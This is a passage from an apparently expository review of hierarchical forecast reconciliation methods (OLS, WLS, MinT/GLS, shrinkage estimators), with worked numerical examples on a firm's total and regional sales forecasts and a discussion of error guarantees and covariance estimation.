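WLS by structure is the structural scaling method described earlier. MinT(Shrink) keeps the estimated variances and moves every estimated correlation towards zero, which makes the covariance estimate more stable when the history is short.

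A method can be optimal even if its matrix in the table is wrong. Wickramasuriya notes that a forecaster who uses OLS need not believe that all base errors have equal variances and no correlation, since Σ_h = kI gives the same weights. If the firm's coherency errors were uncorrelated and each had a variance of 3, the base errors would have variances of 19.6, 7 and 12 and would be clearly correlated, but OLS would still be the best among methods with GS = I.

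### Different meanings of "GLS"

Sources use the name "GLS" for formulas with different covariance matrices. Hyndman and colleagues applied it to the formula with Σ_h. Wickramasuriya and *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* (2021) keep that meaning and use "MinT" for the formula with W_h. But in his 2017 talk *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation*, Hyndman used "GLS" for MinT(Shrink), the version with a shrunken estimate of W₁.

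The notation also varies between papers. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) uses Σ_h for the base error covariance, which most of the earlier papers call W_h. Møller and colleagues use Σ_h for the covariance of what they call the reconciliation error. They also swap n and m, using n for the total number of series and m for the number of bottom-level series.

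*Hierarchical learning, forecasting coherent spatio-temporal individual and aggregated building loads* (2023) defines the coherency errors as ỹ − ŷ, and its GLS formula requires the inverse of their covariance matrix. This definition cannot work as written, because these errors are the regression residuals with the sign reversed. Their covariance matrix therefore has rank at most m−n and no ordinary inverse, although the paper assumes that it is positive definite.

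The safest way to identify a paper's covariance matrix is to check how the paper defines its errors. If they are differences between forecasts and actual values, the matrix is W_h, whatever name or symbol the paper uses.

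## How do correlated errors change the adjustments?

GLS adjusts each forecast according to how closely its past errors have moved with incoherence. Correlations between errors matter only if they change this relationship. They can enlarge an adjustment, remove it or reverse its direction, but the OLS weights remain optimal under some strong correlations.

### The adjustment as a regression

In the GLS formula

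ỹ = ŷ − W_hU(U'W_hU)⁻¹U'ŷ,

the matrix in front of the incoherence U'ŷ looks forbidding, but Nguyen and colleagues show that it consists of ordinary regression coefficients. Suppose a forecaster has kept T past forecasts of every series. Let Y hold the actual values and Ŷ the base forecasts, with one row per date. The past errors are then E = Y − Ŷ, and the past incoherences are Z = ŶU. Actual values add up, so YU = 0, and the sample covariance matrix Ŵ = E'E/T gives

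```
EU              =  −Z
ŴU              =  −E'Z / T
U'ŴU            =  Z'Z / T
−ŴU(U'ŴU)⁻¹     =  E'Z(Z'Z)⁻¹
```

Each row of the last matrix holds the coefficients from a least squares regression, without an intercept, of one series' past errors on the past incoherences. MinT(Sample) uses these coefficients and the current incoherence to predict each series' current error, then adds the prediction to the base forecast. The relation EU = −Z also holds for the predicted errors and the current incoherence, so adding the predictions cancels the incoherence exactly and the reconciled forecasts add up.

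Møller and colleagues proved the same equivalence for the bottom-level series. They also showed that the coefficients do not depend on the covariance of the regression residuals, because every series has the same explanatory variables. A forecaster can therefore run a separate regression for each series and ignore correlations between the residuals. In *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models*, Rønlev-Knudsen, Madsen and Møller (2026) use this regression form to update the weights as new observations arrive, and apply it to district heating demand forecasts.

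For a single total and its parts, the gap is the only explanatory variable. Each coefficient is the covariance between a series' error and the gap, divided by the variance of the gap. OLS fixes the firm's coefficients at −1/3 for the total and 1/3 for each region.

### Independent errors

Suppose the firm's three base forecasts have independent errors with variances of 9 for the total, 4 for the first region and 1 for the second. The variance of the gap is then 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The total's error accounts for 9/14 of this variance, so GLS takes 9/14 of the gap of 10 out of the total. It adds 4/14 of the gap to the first region and 1/14 to the second:

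| | Total | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecast | 110 | 60 | 40 |
| OLS | 106.67 | 63.33 | 43.33 |
| GLS | 103.57 | 62.86 | 40.71 |

The same pattern can appear in forecasts of small counts, where errors are not normally distributed. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (2022) gives an example using Poisson distributions, whose variances equal their means. The forecasts are 2 and 4 for two parts and 9 for their total, and the paper's method changes them to 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2. GLS with variances of 2, 4 and 9 gives the same numbers.

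To compare the accuracy of OLS and GLS, we need the variances of the reconciled errors. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation*, give their covariance matrix under GLS as

W_h − W_hU(U'W_hU)⁻¹U'W_h.

For the firm's total, this gives 9 − 9²/14 = 3.21. OLS gives the total's own forecast a weight of 2/3 and each regional forecast a weight of 1/3, so the variance is (4/9)(9) + (1/9)(4) + (1/9)(1) = 4.56.

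| Error variance | Total | Region 1 | Region 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| OLS | 4.56 | 2.89 | 1.89 | 9.33 |
| GLS | 3.21 | 2.86 | 0.93 | 7.00 |

OLS improves the forecasts overall but nearly doubles the error variance of the second region, which had the most accurate forecast. It adds a third of the gap to that forecast, although the forecast's error accounts for only a fourteenth of the gap's variance. With a single gap, an adjustment in the right direction lowers a series' error variance as long as it is less than twice the GLS adjustment. For the second region, the OLS adjustment is almost five times the GLS adjustment. For the first region, OLS adds 3.33 and GLS adds 2.86, and the error variances are almost the same.

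GLS reduces each series' error variance by a proportion equal to the R² of the regression, which here is the squared correlation between the series' error and the gap. The reduction is 64% for the total, 29% for the first region and 7% for the second.

These variances do not depend on the size of the current gap, because the calculation treats the covariance matrix as known. The firm's gap of 10 is 2.7 standard deviations from zero, so the forecaster might reasonably suspect that the errors are larger than the matrix implies. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) treats the matrix as uncertain. Its formula for the point forecasts has the same form, but the reconciled forecast distributions widen as the gap grows.

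### Adding a correlation

We now keep the error variances at 9, 4 and 1 but let one pair of errors be correlated. A covariance of 1 or −1 between the two regions corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, and a covariance of 3 between the total and the first region corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

| Covariance | Variance of the gap | Total | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 103.57 | 62.86 | 40.71 |
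| +1 between the regions | 16 | 104.38 | 63.13 | 41.25 |
| −1 between the regions | 12 | 102.50 | 62.50 | 40.00 |
| +3 between the total and region 1 | 8 | 102.50 | 61.25 | 41.25 |

With a positive covariance, the regions' errors tend to have the same sign, so the error variance of their sum rises from 5 to 7. This makes the sum a less reliable check on the total, so GLS takes only 9/16 of the gap out of the total and adds more to both regions. The second region's share rises most in proportion, from 1/14 to 2/16. When the second region's forecast is too low, the first region's is now probably too low as well, so the second region's error has twice the covariance with the gap.

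With a negative covariance, the regional errors partly cancel, and the error variance of their sum falls to 3. The sum is now more accurate, so GLS subtracts 9/12 of the gap from the total forecast. It leaves the second region's forecast unchanged. When that forecast is one unit too low, the first region's is on average one unit too high, so the two errors cancel on average in the sum and the gap gives no information about the second region's error.

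A stronger negative correlation reverses the second region's adjustment. If the covariance is −1.5, GLS gives 101.82, 62.27 and 39.55. The second region's forecast falls even though the regional forecasts together have to rise. The gap suggests that the first region's forecast is too low, and if so, the second region's is probably too high.

In a hierarchy, the forecast errors of a total and its parts are usually positively correlated. Errors that the total and the first region share cancel out of the gap, so the gap gives little information about them. With a covariance of 3 between the total's and the first region's errors, GLS adjusts both regions by 1.25, even though the first region has four times the error variance of the second.

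The next table shows how much accuracy the forecaster loses by ignoring these correlations. It gives the sum of the three error variances, which is 14 for the base forecasts in every case.

| Covariance | OLS | WLS | GLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.33 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| +1 between the regions | 8.67 | 7.29 | 7.13 |
| −1 between the regions | 10.00 | 6.71 | 6.50 |
| +3 between the total and region 1 | 11.33 | 9.57 | 9.25 |

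WLS uses the correct variances but ignores the correlation, and its sum is only 2% to 3.5% higher than GLS's. OLS also ignores the differences in variance, and its sum is 22% to 54% higher than GLS's in the three correlated cases. A forecaster with these errors would gain far more from estimating the variances well than from estimating the correlations.

### Two cases in which variances mislead

WLS doesn't always do so well. In the common-factor example of Nguyen and colleagues, the forecast of each series uses only that series' past. The error variance is 4.99 for the total and 1.80 for each part, so WLS would adjust the total by 58% of any gap between it and the sum of the parts. GLS leaves the total unchanged and divides the gap equally between the parts.

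This is because both parts respond to the hidden factor in the same way and have equally variable noise, so the history of their sum contains as much information about the factor as their separate histories do. The forecast of the total already uses this information, so nothing known in advance, including the gap, can predict its error. The total has the largest error variance, but all of it comes from shocks that could not have been predicted from past data.

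In the simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, GLS lowers the total MSE by 0.4% and OLS lowers it by 0.2%. WLS, calculated from the model's covariance matrix, produces no improvement. The differences are tiny because the gap has a standard deviation of only about 0.22.

The differences become large when one forecaster knows something that the others don't. Nguyen and colleagues change the example so that the forecast of the second part uses the next period's value of the factor. If the factor is about to rise unexpectedly, that forecast goes up but the other two do not, so the forecasts of the parts add up to more than the forecast of the total. This gap suggests that the other two forecasts are both too low.

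The covariance matrix for this case implies errors with a correlation of 0.83 between the total and the first part, 0.45 between the total and the second part, and zero between the parts. If the parts exceed the total by one unit, the adjustments are

| | Total | Part 1 | Part 2 (informed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | +0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| WLS | +0.64 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| GLS | +1.87 | +0.87 | 0 |

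OLS and WLS both lower the first part's forecast when it should rise, and both make the informed forecast worse. GLS raises the total by more than the gap, so it can raise the first part too.

Over 10,000 simulated forecasts, OLS reduced the total MSE only from 7.776 to 7.508, while GLS reduced it to 4.343. The covariance matrix implies a total MSE of about 6.6 for WLS, so most of the gain from GLS here depends on the correlations. GLS does not reach the theoretical minimum of 4 because it uses the informed forecast only through its effect on the gap.

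### When OLS and GLS agree

GLS has the only weighting matrix G that satisfies both GS = I and GW_hU = 0. The OLS matrix (S'S)⁻¹S' always satisfies the first equation. It satisfies the second if (S'S)⁻¹S'W_hU = 0, and since S'S is invertible, this means

S'W_hU = 0.

OLS and GLS therefore give the same forecasts for every ŷ exactly when this condition holds.

For a total and its parts, the condition requires every forecast error to contribute equally to the variance of the gap. That means the entries of W_hU must be equal in size, positive for the total and negative for each part. Independent errors with variances of 9, 4 and 1 give W_hU = (9, −4, −1)', so OLS is not optimal.

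Statisticians worked out the general form of this result long before anyone applied it to forecasts. Mukasa and Tsukuda (2024), in *Equality between two general ridge estimators*, trace it to a 1948 remark by Anderson and a 1967 proof by Rao. In the notation of reconciliation, Rao's theorem states that OLS and GLS agree if and only if

W_h = SΓS' + UΔU'

for some positive definite matrices Γ and Δ. The first term describes errors that add up across the hierarchy, and the second describes errors orthogonal to them, which cause the incoherence. Each kind may have any covariance matrix, but the two kinds must be uncorrelated with each other.

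*Parameter-free conditions for equality of general ridge estimators under spatial error models* (Mukasa, 2026) cites an equivalent condition that Zyskind published in 1967. The covariance matrix must commute with the OLS projection S(S'S)⁻¹S', meaning that their product is the same in either order. A forecaster can check this without constructing U.

### Strong correlations that leave OLS optimal

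One family of covariance matrices satisfies the condition however strong the correlations are:

W_h = kI + SΩS',

where k is a positive constant and Ω is any covariance matrix for the bottom-level series. Since S'U = 0, multiplying by U gives W_hU = kU, and therefore S'W_hU = kS'U = 0. This is the case Σ_h = kI from the previous section, with Ω as the covariance matrix of the shocks.

For example, let k = 1, and let the regional shocks have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1. With the total first, the base error covariance is

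```
         8   5   2
W_h  =   5   5   1
         2   1   2
```

The total's error has a correlation of 0.79 with the first region's error and 0.50 with the second's, and the two regions' errors have a correlation of 0.32. Even so, the three errors have covariances of equal size with the gap, since W_hU = (8 − 5 − 2, 5 − 5 − 1, 2 − 1 − 2)' = (1, −1, −1)'. GLS therefore makes the same adjustments as OLS. Both lower the error variances from 8, 5 and 2 to 7.67, 4.67 and 1.67, and their sum from 15 to 14.

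WLS does worse here, with a sum of 14.24, although it uses correct variances and OLS uses none. It closes 8/15 of the gap by adjusting the total, because the total has the largest error variance, at 8. But 7 of those 8 units come from shocks to the regions, which cancel out of the gap. The total forecast therefore contributes only one unit of variance to the gap, the same as each regional forecast.

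Making the shocks a hundred times larger raises the total's correlations with the regions to 0.94 and 0.75, and OLS is still optimal. In the earlier example, the errors were independent, but the OLS sum of 9.33 was a third higher than the GLS sum of 7.00. The size of the correlations is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecaster needs GLS, which depends on each error's covariance with the gap. The variances and correlations together determine that covariance.

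Unequal variances can make OLS suboptimal whatever the correlations are. Suppose the error variances are 9 for the total and 4 and 1 for the two regions. OLS is then optimal only if the regional errors have a covariance of 2 + k/2, where k is now a third of the variance of the gap. But errors with standard deviations of 2 and 1 cannot have a covariance above 2, so k must be 0, which means the forecasts already add up.

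When a hierarchy has only one total, every covariance matrix that makes OLS optimal has the form kI + SΩS', where Ω can be any symmetric matrix that keeps W_h positive definite. Hierarchies with more totals allow other forms too, because Δ in Rao's theorem can then be any positive definite matrix. But their covariance matrices must also satisfy more equations. S'W_hU has n rows and m−n columns, so the condition consists of 2 equations for the firm and 2,695 for the hierarchy of 112 series. A sample covariance matrix will almost never satisfy all of them exactly, so MinT(Sample) will differ from OLS in practice, even if the true covariance matrix makes OLS optimal.

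## What does each method guarantee?

OLS never gives a higher total squared error than the base forecasts, though it can make some individual forecasts worse. MinT can give a higher total than the base forecasts on a particular occasion, but if its covariance matrix is correct, no other method with GS = I gives any series a lower average squared error.

### OLS lowers the total squared error every time

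OLS moves the firm's base forecasts to the nearest point on the plane of coherent forecasts, so it moves them at a right angle to that plane. Actual sales add up, so they lie on the plane too. The base forecasts, the OLS forecasts and actual sales are therefore the corners of a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖y − ŷ‖² = ‖y − ỹ‖² + ‖ỹ − ŷ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The total squared error falls by exactly the sum of the squared adjustments. Panagiotelis and colleagues proved this guarantee for hierarchies of any size. It requires no covariance matrix and no assumption that the forecasts are unbiased.

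For the firm, the squared adjustments sum to 33.3, so the forecaster knows before the month begins that OLS will lower the total squared error by that amount. The table compares three possible months, using the MinT forecasts of (104, 63, 41) from the earlier example.

| Actual sales (total, regions) | Base | OLS | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105, 62, 43 | 38 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 100, 60, 40 | 100 | 66.7 | 26 |
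| 114, 64, 50 | 132 | 98.7 | 182 |

The guarantee covers only the total squared error across all series, so an individual forecast can get worse. In the second month, both regional base forecasts are exactly right, and OLS makes each of them wrong by 3.3 units.

The guarantee also depends on the constraints being linear. If one series must equal the square of another, the coherent forecasts form a curve, and moving a forecast to the nearest point on it can increase the error when the curve bends towards the forecast. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) show in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* that this is a practical problem. The average of a squared variable is at least the square of its average, so the best separate forecasts of the two series tend to fall on the side of the curve where the guarantee fails.

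### MinT can do worse on a given occasion

MinT is usually an oblique projection, meaning that it moves the base forecasts to the plane at a slant. In the third month of the table, it raises the total squared error from 132 to 182.

Wickramasuriya explains how this can happen using singular values. For any method with GS = I, the reconciled error is SG times the base error. The largest singular value of SG, written σ, is the most by which SG can lengthen a vector, so

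‖y − ỹ‖² ≤ σ²‖y − ŷ‖².

Because SG leaves coherent vectors unchanged, σ is at least 1. It equals 1 only for OLS, the one orthogonal projection.

For a single total and its parts, σ² is the number of series times the sum of the squared shares of the gap. The firm's MinT shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so σ² = 3 × 0.46 = 1.38. MinT can therefore raise the total squared error by at most 38%, and the third month comes very close to that limit. Bottom-up adjusts only the total, so its σ² is 3. With 99 shops instead of two regions, its σ² would be 100. If the forecast of the total were exactly right and every shop sold one unit more than forecast, bottom-up would raise the total squared error from 99 to 9,900.

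How often MinT does worse than the base forecasts depends on the size of the gap. If the firm's errors are normally distributed with the covariance matrix used earlier, then when the gap is 10, MinT lowers the total squared error by 46 on average, while OLS always lowers it by 33.3. But MinT's gain has a standard deviation of about 37, so MinT increases the error in about 11% of such months. With a more typical gap of 3.2, MinT does worse about 35% of the time, because its average gain is then small compared with the chance variation in sales.

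### The measure of error decides which guarantee holds

The 2019 MinT paper argued that MinT forecasts are always at least as good as the base forecasts. Its proof used a different measure of error,

(y − ŷ)'W_h⁻¹(y − ŷ),

which weights the errors by the inverse of their covariance matrix. As Wickramasuriya reports, Panagiotelis and co-authors pointed out that the argument holds only for this measure.

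In the third month, the weighted error falls from 18.2 to 8.2, even though the plain sum of squares rises. The base errors are 4 for the total and 4 and 10 for the regions, so the regional errors add up to 10 more than the total's error. This gap has a variance of only 10, so it adds a large penalty of 10²/10 = 10 to the weighted error. MinT removes that penalty whatever the sales turn out to be, but this is of little use to a firm whose costs depend on how many units each forecast misses by.

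Principato, Stoltz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data*, give a general version of both results. Let Q be any positive definite matrix of weights, and measure error by (y − ŷ)'Q(y − ŷ). The method with

G = (S'QS)⁻¹S'Q

never increases this error. With Q = I, it is OLS. With Q = W_h⁻¹, it is MinT. If Q is diagonal and holds the inverse of each error variance, it is WLS, which therefore never increases the sum of squared errors when each is divided by its series' error variance. This may suit a forecaster who doesn't want the national series to dominate the total.

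A forecaster can therefore choose Q to reflect how much different errors matter and get a guarantee that holds every time, whatever the covariance matrix. MinT's guarantee holds only on average and requires the true covariance matrix, but it applies to every Q.

### MinT has the lowest average error for every series

Wickramasuriya proved in 2021 that, if the base forecasts are unbiased and MinT uses the true W_h, MinT has a total MSE no higher than OLS, and OLS has a lower total MSE than the base forecasts. For each individual series, MinT's MSE is also no higher than that of OLS or the base forecasts.

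MinT gives no series a higher error variance than OLS does, because no other G with GS = I gives any series a lower error variance than MinT, as shown earlier. MinT also gives no series a higher error variance than the base forecasts do, because it lowers their error covariance matrix by W_hU(U'W_hU)⁻¹U'W_h, whose diagonal entries cannot be negative. The guarantee for OLS over the base forecasts covers only the trace of the error covariance matrix, which is the sum of the error variances. By Pythagoras' theorem, OLS lowers the trace by the average sum of squared adjustments.

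The firm's error variances follow this order:

| Error variance | Total | Region 1 | Region 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.6 | 7.00 | 10.0 | 39.6 |
| OLS | 19.7 | 6.11 | 10.4 | 36.3 |
| MinT | 19.0 | 6.10 | 9.9 | 35.0 |

OLS makes the second region's forecast worse on average, which the theorem allows. MinT improves all three.

Wickramasuriya also notes that, for a given estimate of W_h, normal prediction intervals are wider for OLS than for MinT. MinT minimises the variances implied by the estimated matrix, so its intervals are at least as narrow as those from OLS even when the estimate is poor. The narrower intervals are therefore not evidence that MinT is more accurate.

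Principato and colleagues extend both kinds of guarantee to intervals from conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the ranked errors of past forecasts. If the forecaster chooses a weight for each series, the matching projection does not increase the weighted sum of expected squared interval lengths. With the true covariance matrix, MinT gives every series the lowest expected squared length of any projection. These guarantees hold even if the forecasts have a constant bias, because it cancels out of the length. But the proofs assume that errors are independent over time and have an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal. Principato and colleagues acknowledge that time series typically violate the independence assumption.

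### The objection about unbiasedness

The theorem compares MinT only with other methods that satisfy GS = I. That restriction keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased. In the 2019 paper, "unbiased" has the strong meaning described earlier, that nothing in the history of any series helps to predict the errors.

Nguyen and colleagues object that most studies forecast each series from its own past. Such forecasts can satisfy the assumption only if no series' past helps predict another series. This condition holds at only one point in the 2019 paper's simulation design, and they consider it very unlikely in real data.

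If a forecast uses only past data and its errors average zero given all those data, as the assumption requires, it must equal the conditional mean. Conditional means add up across the hierarchy, so these forecasts would not need reconciling. Under the assumption, forecasts can fail to add up only because of mistakes unrelated to anything in the data, such as random slips in a manager's judgement.

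The 2021 ordering still holds despite the objection, because the MinT formula does not depend on unbiasedness. But the objection undermines the reason for considering only methods with GS = I. Under that condition, a forecast can affect the others only through the incoherence, so any other useful information in it is unused.

One response is to keep GS = I and correct bias separately. Panagiotelis and colleagues propose correcting biased base forecasts before reconciling them, and in their study of Australian tourism the two steps together did better than either alone. Subtracting the average error can remove a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, but it doesn't remove errors that the past of another series could predict.

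### Dropping the condition GS = I

In an earlier example from Nguyen and colleagues, the forecast of the second part uses the next value of the hidden factor. Since both parts respond to the factor in the same way, this informed forecast is the best available for both, and twice its value is the best forecast of the total. The best weighting matrix is

```
       0   0   1
G  =   0   0   1
```

Suppose the base forecasts are 3.2 for the total and 1.8 and 1.4 for the parts. They already add up, so OLS, WLS and MinT all leave them unchanged. The matrix above changes them to 2.8, 1.4 and 1.4, which are better forecasts. A rule against changing coherent forecasts prevents this improvement, although the rule seems sensible when nothing else is known.

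Ben Taieb and Koo dropped the rule in 2019. *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* describes their starting point, which is to split the total MSE into squared bias and variance. With the sign of the second term corrected, the bias of the reconciled forecasts is

SG × (bias of the base forecasts) + (SGS − S)β.

Reconciled forecasts can be biased because the base forecasts were already biased or because reconciliation breaks SGS = S. MinT assumes the base forecasts are unbiased, imposes SGS = S and minimises the variance. Ben Taieb and Koo instead minimise the MSE, accepting some bias if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

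Their method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the G that would have produced the smallest squared errors over a set of past forecasts held back from fitting the models. If B holds the actual bottom-level values in that period and Ŷ the base forecasts, with one row per date, then

G = B'Ŷ(Ŷ'Ŷ)⁻¹.

Each row of G contains the coefficients from an ordinary regression of one bottom-level series on all m base forecasts.

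Wickramasuriya studied the theoretical version, called unconstrained MinT or MinT-U, which uses true averages instead of sample averages. Its MSE is no higher than MinT's for any series. MinT can be seen as a regression of each base error on the m−n incoherences, and MinT-U as a regression on all m base forecasts. The incoherences are combinations of the base forecasts, so the larger regression predicts at least as well.

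Information combination (IComb), the method of Nguyen and colleagues, regresses every series in the hierarchy on all the base forecasts. Without further refinements, it is the same as the sample version of MinT-U. Its forecasts add up automatically because every series has the same explanatory variables, so the coefficients for a total equal the sum of those for its parts. The forecaster can also add an intercept or forecasts from other sources. In the example with the informed forecast, IComb with the correct coefficients reached the theoretical minimum MSE, apart from simulation error.

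### Why these methods need more data

The theoretical advantage of dropping the constraint GS = I assumes that the forecaster knows the true averages. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients, and there are many more of them without the constraint. For the hierarchy of 112 series, each regression has 35 explanatory variables in MinT(Sample) and 112 in an unconstrained method. Nguyen and colleagues start with 120 months of data, which would leave the unconstrained method with only 8 more observations than coefficients in each regression.

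The explanatory variables are also nearly collinear, because the forecast of a total is usually close to the sum of the forecasts of its parts. This makes the estimates of their separate coefficients very imprecise. In one of Wickramasuriya's simulations, with 43 series and 100 training observations, the unconstrained method fitted past data much better than MinT, but its forecasts of new data were less accurate than the unreconciled forecasts.

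Growth in the series creates another difficulty. With GS = I, the reconciled error depends only on the base errors, so perfect base forecasts stay perfect even if sales double. Without it, the error is

y − ỹ = (I − SG)y + SG(y − ŷ),

and the first term depends on the level of sales. Coefficients that worked well for a small firm may work badly once it has grown. Wickramasuriya's estimates of the unconstrained weights accordingly assume that the series themselves are stationary, meaning that their averages and covariances don't change over time. MinT's usual covariance estimates require this only of the forecast errors.

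Nguyen and colleagues reduce the estimation problem with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero by penalising large ones. If the forecaster first subtracts each series' average, the shrinkage pulls the forecasts towards their historical means. For series that grow over time, they suggest shrinking towards a random walk with drift, which predicts the latest value plus the average past change. The penalty must be equally strong for every series, or the forecasts may no longer add up. Another version uses the multivariate lasso, a penalty that can remove an uninformative base forecast from all the regressions at once.

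## How is the covariance estimated, and what does estimation error cost?

Forecasters estimate the base error covariance from past one-step errors. The estimate is noisy because a hierarchy may have nearly as many series as past dates, or more. This noise carries over into the GLS weights and can reduce accuracy by more than GLS would otherwise gain over OLS. Practical versions of GLS therefore usually shrink the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

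### From past errors to a covariance matrix

The simplest estimate is Ŵ₁, the sample covariance matrix of the one-step errors on T past dates. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* first subtracts each series' average error, which removes any constant bias. Estimates for longer horizons often start from the same matrix.

With m series, Ŵ₁ has m(m+1)/2 distinct entries. Nguyen and colleagues have 112 series, so they must estimate 6,328 entries. They start with 120 months of data, which gives 13,440 errors, or about two per entry. Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series*, have a harder case, with 110 series of semiconductor sales and as few as 24 monthly observations. Their covariance matrix has 6,105 distinct entries (they give 6,160), but 24 months give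 only 2,640 errors.

Each date contributes a matrix of rank one, so Ŵ₁ has rank at most T. With 110 series and 24 dates, Ŵ₁ is singular, so the formula that uses Ŵ₁⁻¹ can't be applied. With 112 series and 120 dates, the inverse exists but is unstable. Some weighted sums of the 112 errors will stay close to zero over those 120 months by chance, and using the inverse amounts to assuming that they reflect almost exact relationships. A few more months of data can change the weights considerably.

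However, MinT(Sample) is easier to estimate than the number of covariance entries would imply. Its regression form has only 35 coefficients per series in this hierarchy, one for each incoherence. The coefficients of the aggregates follow from those of the 77 bottom-level series, so the forecaster estimates 77 × 35 = 2,695 coefficients. In this form, MinT(Sample) needs at least 35 past dates instead of 112.

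### The cost of noisy weights

OLS weights have no sampling error, but they are usually the wrong weights. GLS estimates the right weights with noise. If the errors are normally distributed, average zero and are independent over time, a standard regression result gives the cost of that noise. Estimating the weights from T past dates multiplies every series' reconciled error variance by

(T − 1) / (T − q − 1),

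where q = m−n is the number of incoherences.

The firm's forecasts have only one incoherence, so estimation error reduces accuracy only slightly. The table applies the formula to two of the earlier examples and shows the sum of the three error variances.

| | Independent errors (variances 9, 4, 1) | Large shared shocks (variances 22.6, 7, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 14.0 | 39.6 |
| OLS | 9.33 | 36.3 |
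| GLS, 12 past months | 7.70 | 38.5 |
| GLS, 24 past months | 7.32 | 36.6 |
| GLS, 60 past months | 7.12 | 35.6 |
| GLS, covariance known | 7.00 | 35.0 |

GLS outperforms OLS once the firm has six months of past errors in the first example, but only after 30 months in the second. Unpredictable shocks make up most of the errors in the second example, which makes it harder to estimate the relationship between the errors and the gap. GLS also has less room to improve on OLS there, because OLS is already close to the best possible result.

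With 35 incoherences and 120 months, the factor is 119/84, so estimating the covariance raises the reconciled error variances by 42%. MinT(Sample) then improves a base forecast only if the incoherences explain more than 35/119, or 29%, of that series' error variance. With 60 months, the threshold rises to 59%.

Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes (2021) proposed treating coherence as stochastic and examined the sources and effects of uncertainty in reconciliation, according to Rønlev-Knudsen and colleagues. The reconciled forecasts always add up, but their values depend on the sample used to estimate the weights.

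### Why past errors look too small

Forecasters usually calculate Ŵ₁ from in-sample residuals, the errors a model makes on the data used to fit it. These tend to be smaller than its errors on new data. Suppose a forecaster has two years of monthly sales that vary independently around a fixed seasonal pattern with variance σ², and forecasts each month as the average of its two past values. The residuals will have an average square of σ²/2, but next year's errors will have a variance of 3σ²/2, which is three times as large.

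If every model understated its errors by the same factor, the factor would cancel out of G, leaving the weights unchanged. Uneven understatement distorts the weights, and it can occur when one series has a more flexible model than the others. In the example with independent errors, suppose the residuals of the first region suggest a variance of 4/3 instead of the true 4. GLS would then adjust that region's forecast by 12% of the gap instead of 29%, and the sum of the error variances would rise from 7.00 to 7.72, which is still below the 9.33 from OLS.

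Reconciliation adds a second source of overfitting. With 35 incoherences and 120 months, the reconciled errors of MinT(Sample) in the estimation period have on average only 71% of the variance they would have with the best weights. Future errors have 142%, so a forecaster who relied on the past errors would underestimate the variance by half. A forecaster can avoid both problems by measuring errors on dates held back from fitting, but this leaves fewer dates for estimating the models.

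### Shrinking the correlations

MinT(Shrink), the usual remedy, replaces Ŵ₁ with

Ŵ_shrink = λD̂ + (1 − λ)Ŵ₁,

where D̂ is the diagonal of Ŵ₁ and λ lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies every correlation by 1 − λ. With λ = 0 the method is MinT(Sample), and with λ = 1 it is WLS. For any positive λ, the matrix is invertible as long as every series has some error variance.

The data determine λ through a formula that Schäfer and Strimmer published in 2005:

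```
        sum of estimated Var(r_ij) over all pairs i ≠ j
λ  =   ------------------------------------------------
              sum of r_ij² over all pairs i ≠ j
```

Here r_ij is the sample correlation between the errors of series i and j. Its sampling variance is estimated from how much the product of the two standardised errors varies from date to date. Shrinkage is strong when the correlations are small compared with their sampling noise, and λ is set to 1 if the ratio exceeds 1. If the errors were normal and every true correlation were 0.3, λ would be about 0.36 with 24 dates and 0.09 with 120.

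The same λ applies to every pair, so an error correlation of 0.88 between a total and its largest part, which exists because the total contains the part, shrinks by the same proportion as a chance correlation between two distant regions. This matters because shared errors cancel out of the incoherence only if the covariances are right. The next table applies different amounts of shrinkage to the true covariance matrix from the example with large shared shocks.

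| λ | Variance of the gap | Total's share | Region 1's share | Region 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 13.0 | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 24.8 | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| 1 (WLS) | 39.6 | 57% | 18% | 25% |

Halving the correlations moves the weights most of the way to WLS but raises the sum of the error variances only from 35.0 to 35.25. Estimating the weights from 30 months without shrinkage would raise it to 36.25. This is why shrinkage can help even though its target, a matrix with no correlations, is plainly wrong for a hierarchy.

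### Targets that include correlations

Shrinking the estimate towards a target should distort it less when the target is closer to the true covariance matrix. *A Forecast Combination Framework* uses a target that Ledoit and Wolf developed for stock returns in 2003. The target is based on a model in which each series' error is a multiple of one common factor plus independent noise. The factor at each date is the average error across all series, and regressing each series' errors on it gives that series' multiple and noise variance. For 112 series, the target requires estimating 225 numbers, compared with 6,328 for an unrestricted covariance matrix. The final estimate is a weighted average of this target and Ŵ₁.

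The paper tests it on daily Australian electricity generation, up to seven days ahead, and on monthly Australian unemployment by state and duration of job search, up to twelve months ahead. All base forecasts come from ARIMA models. The table shows the RMSE over all series and horizons.

| | Electricity, 23 series | Unemployment, 63 series |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 11.58 | 24.84 |
| OLS | 11.39 | 22.95 |
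| MinT(Sample) | 11.16 | 24.14 |
| MinT(Shrink) | 11.09 | 24.74 |
| Factor target | 11.08 | 22.60 |

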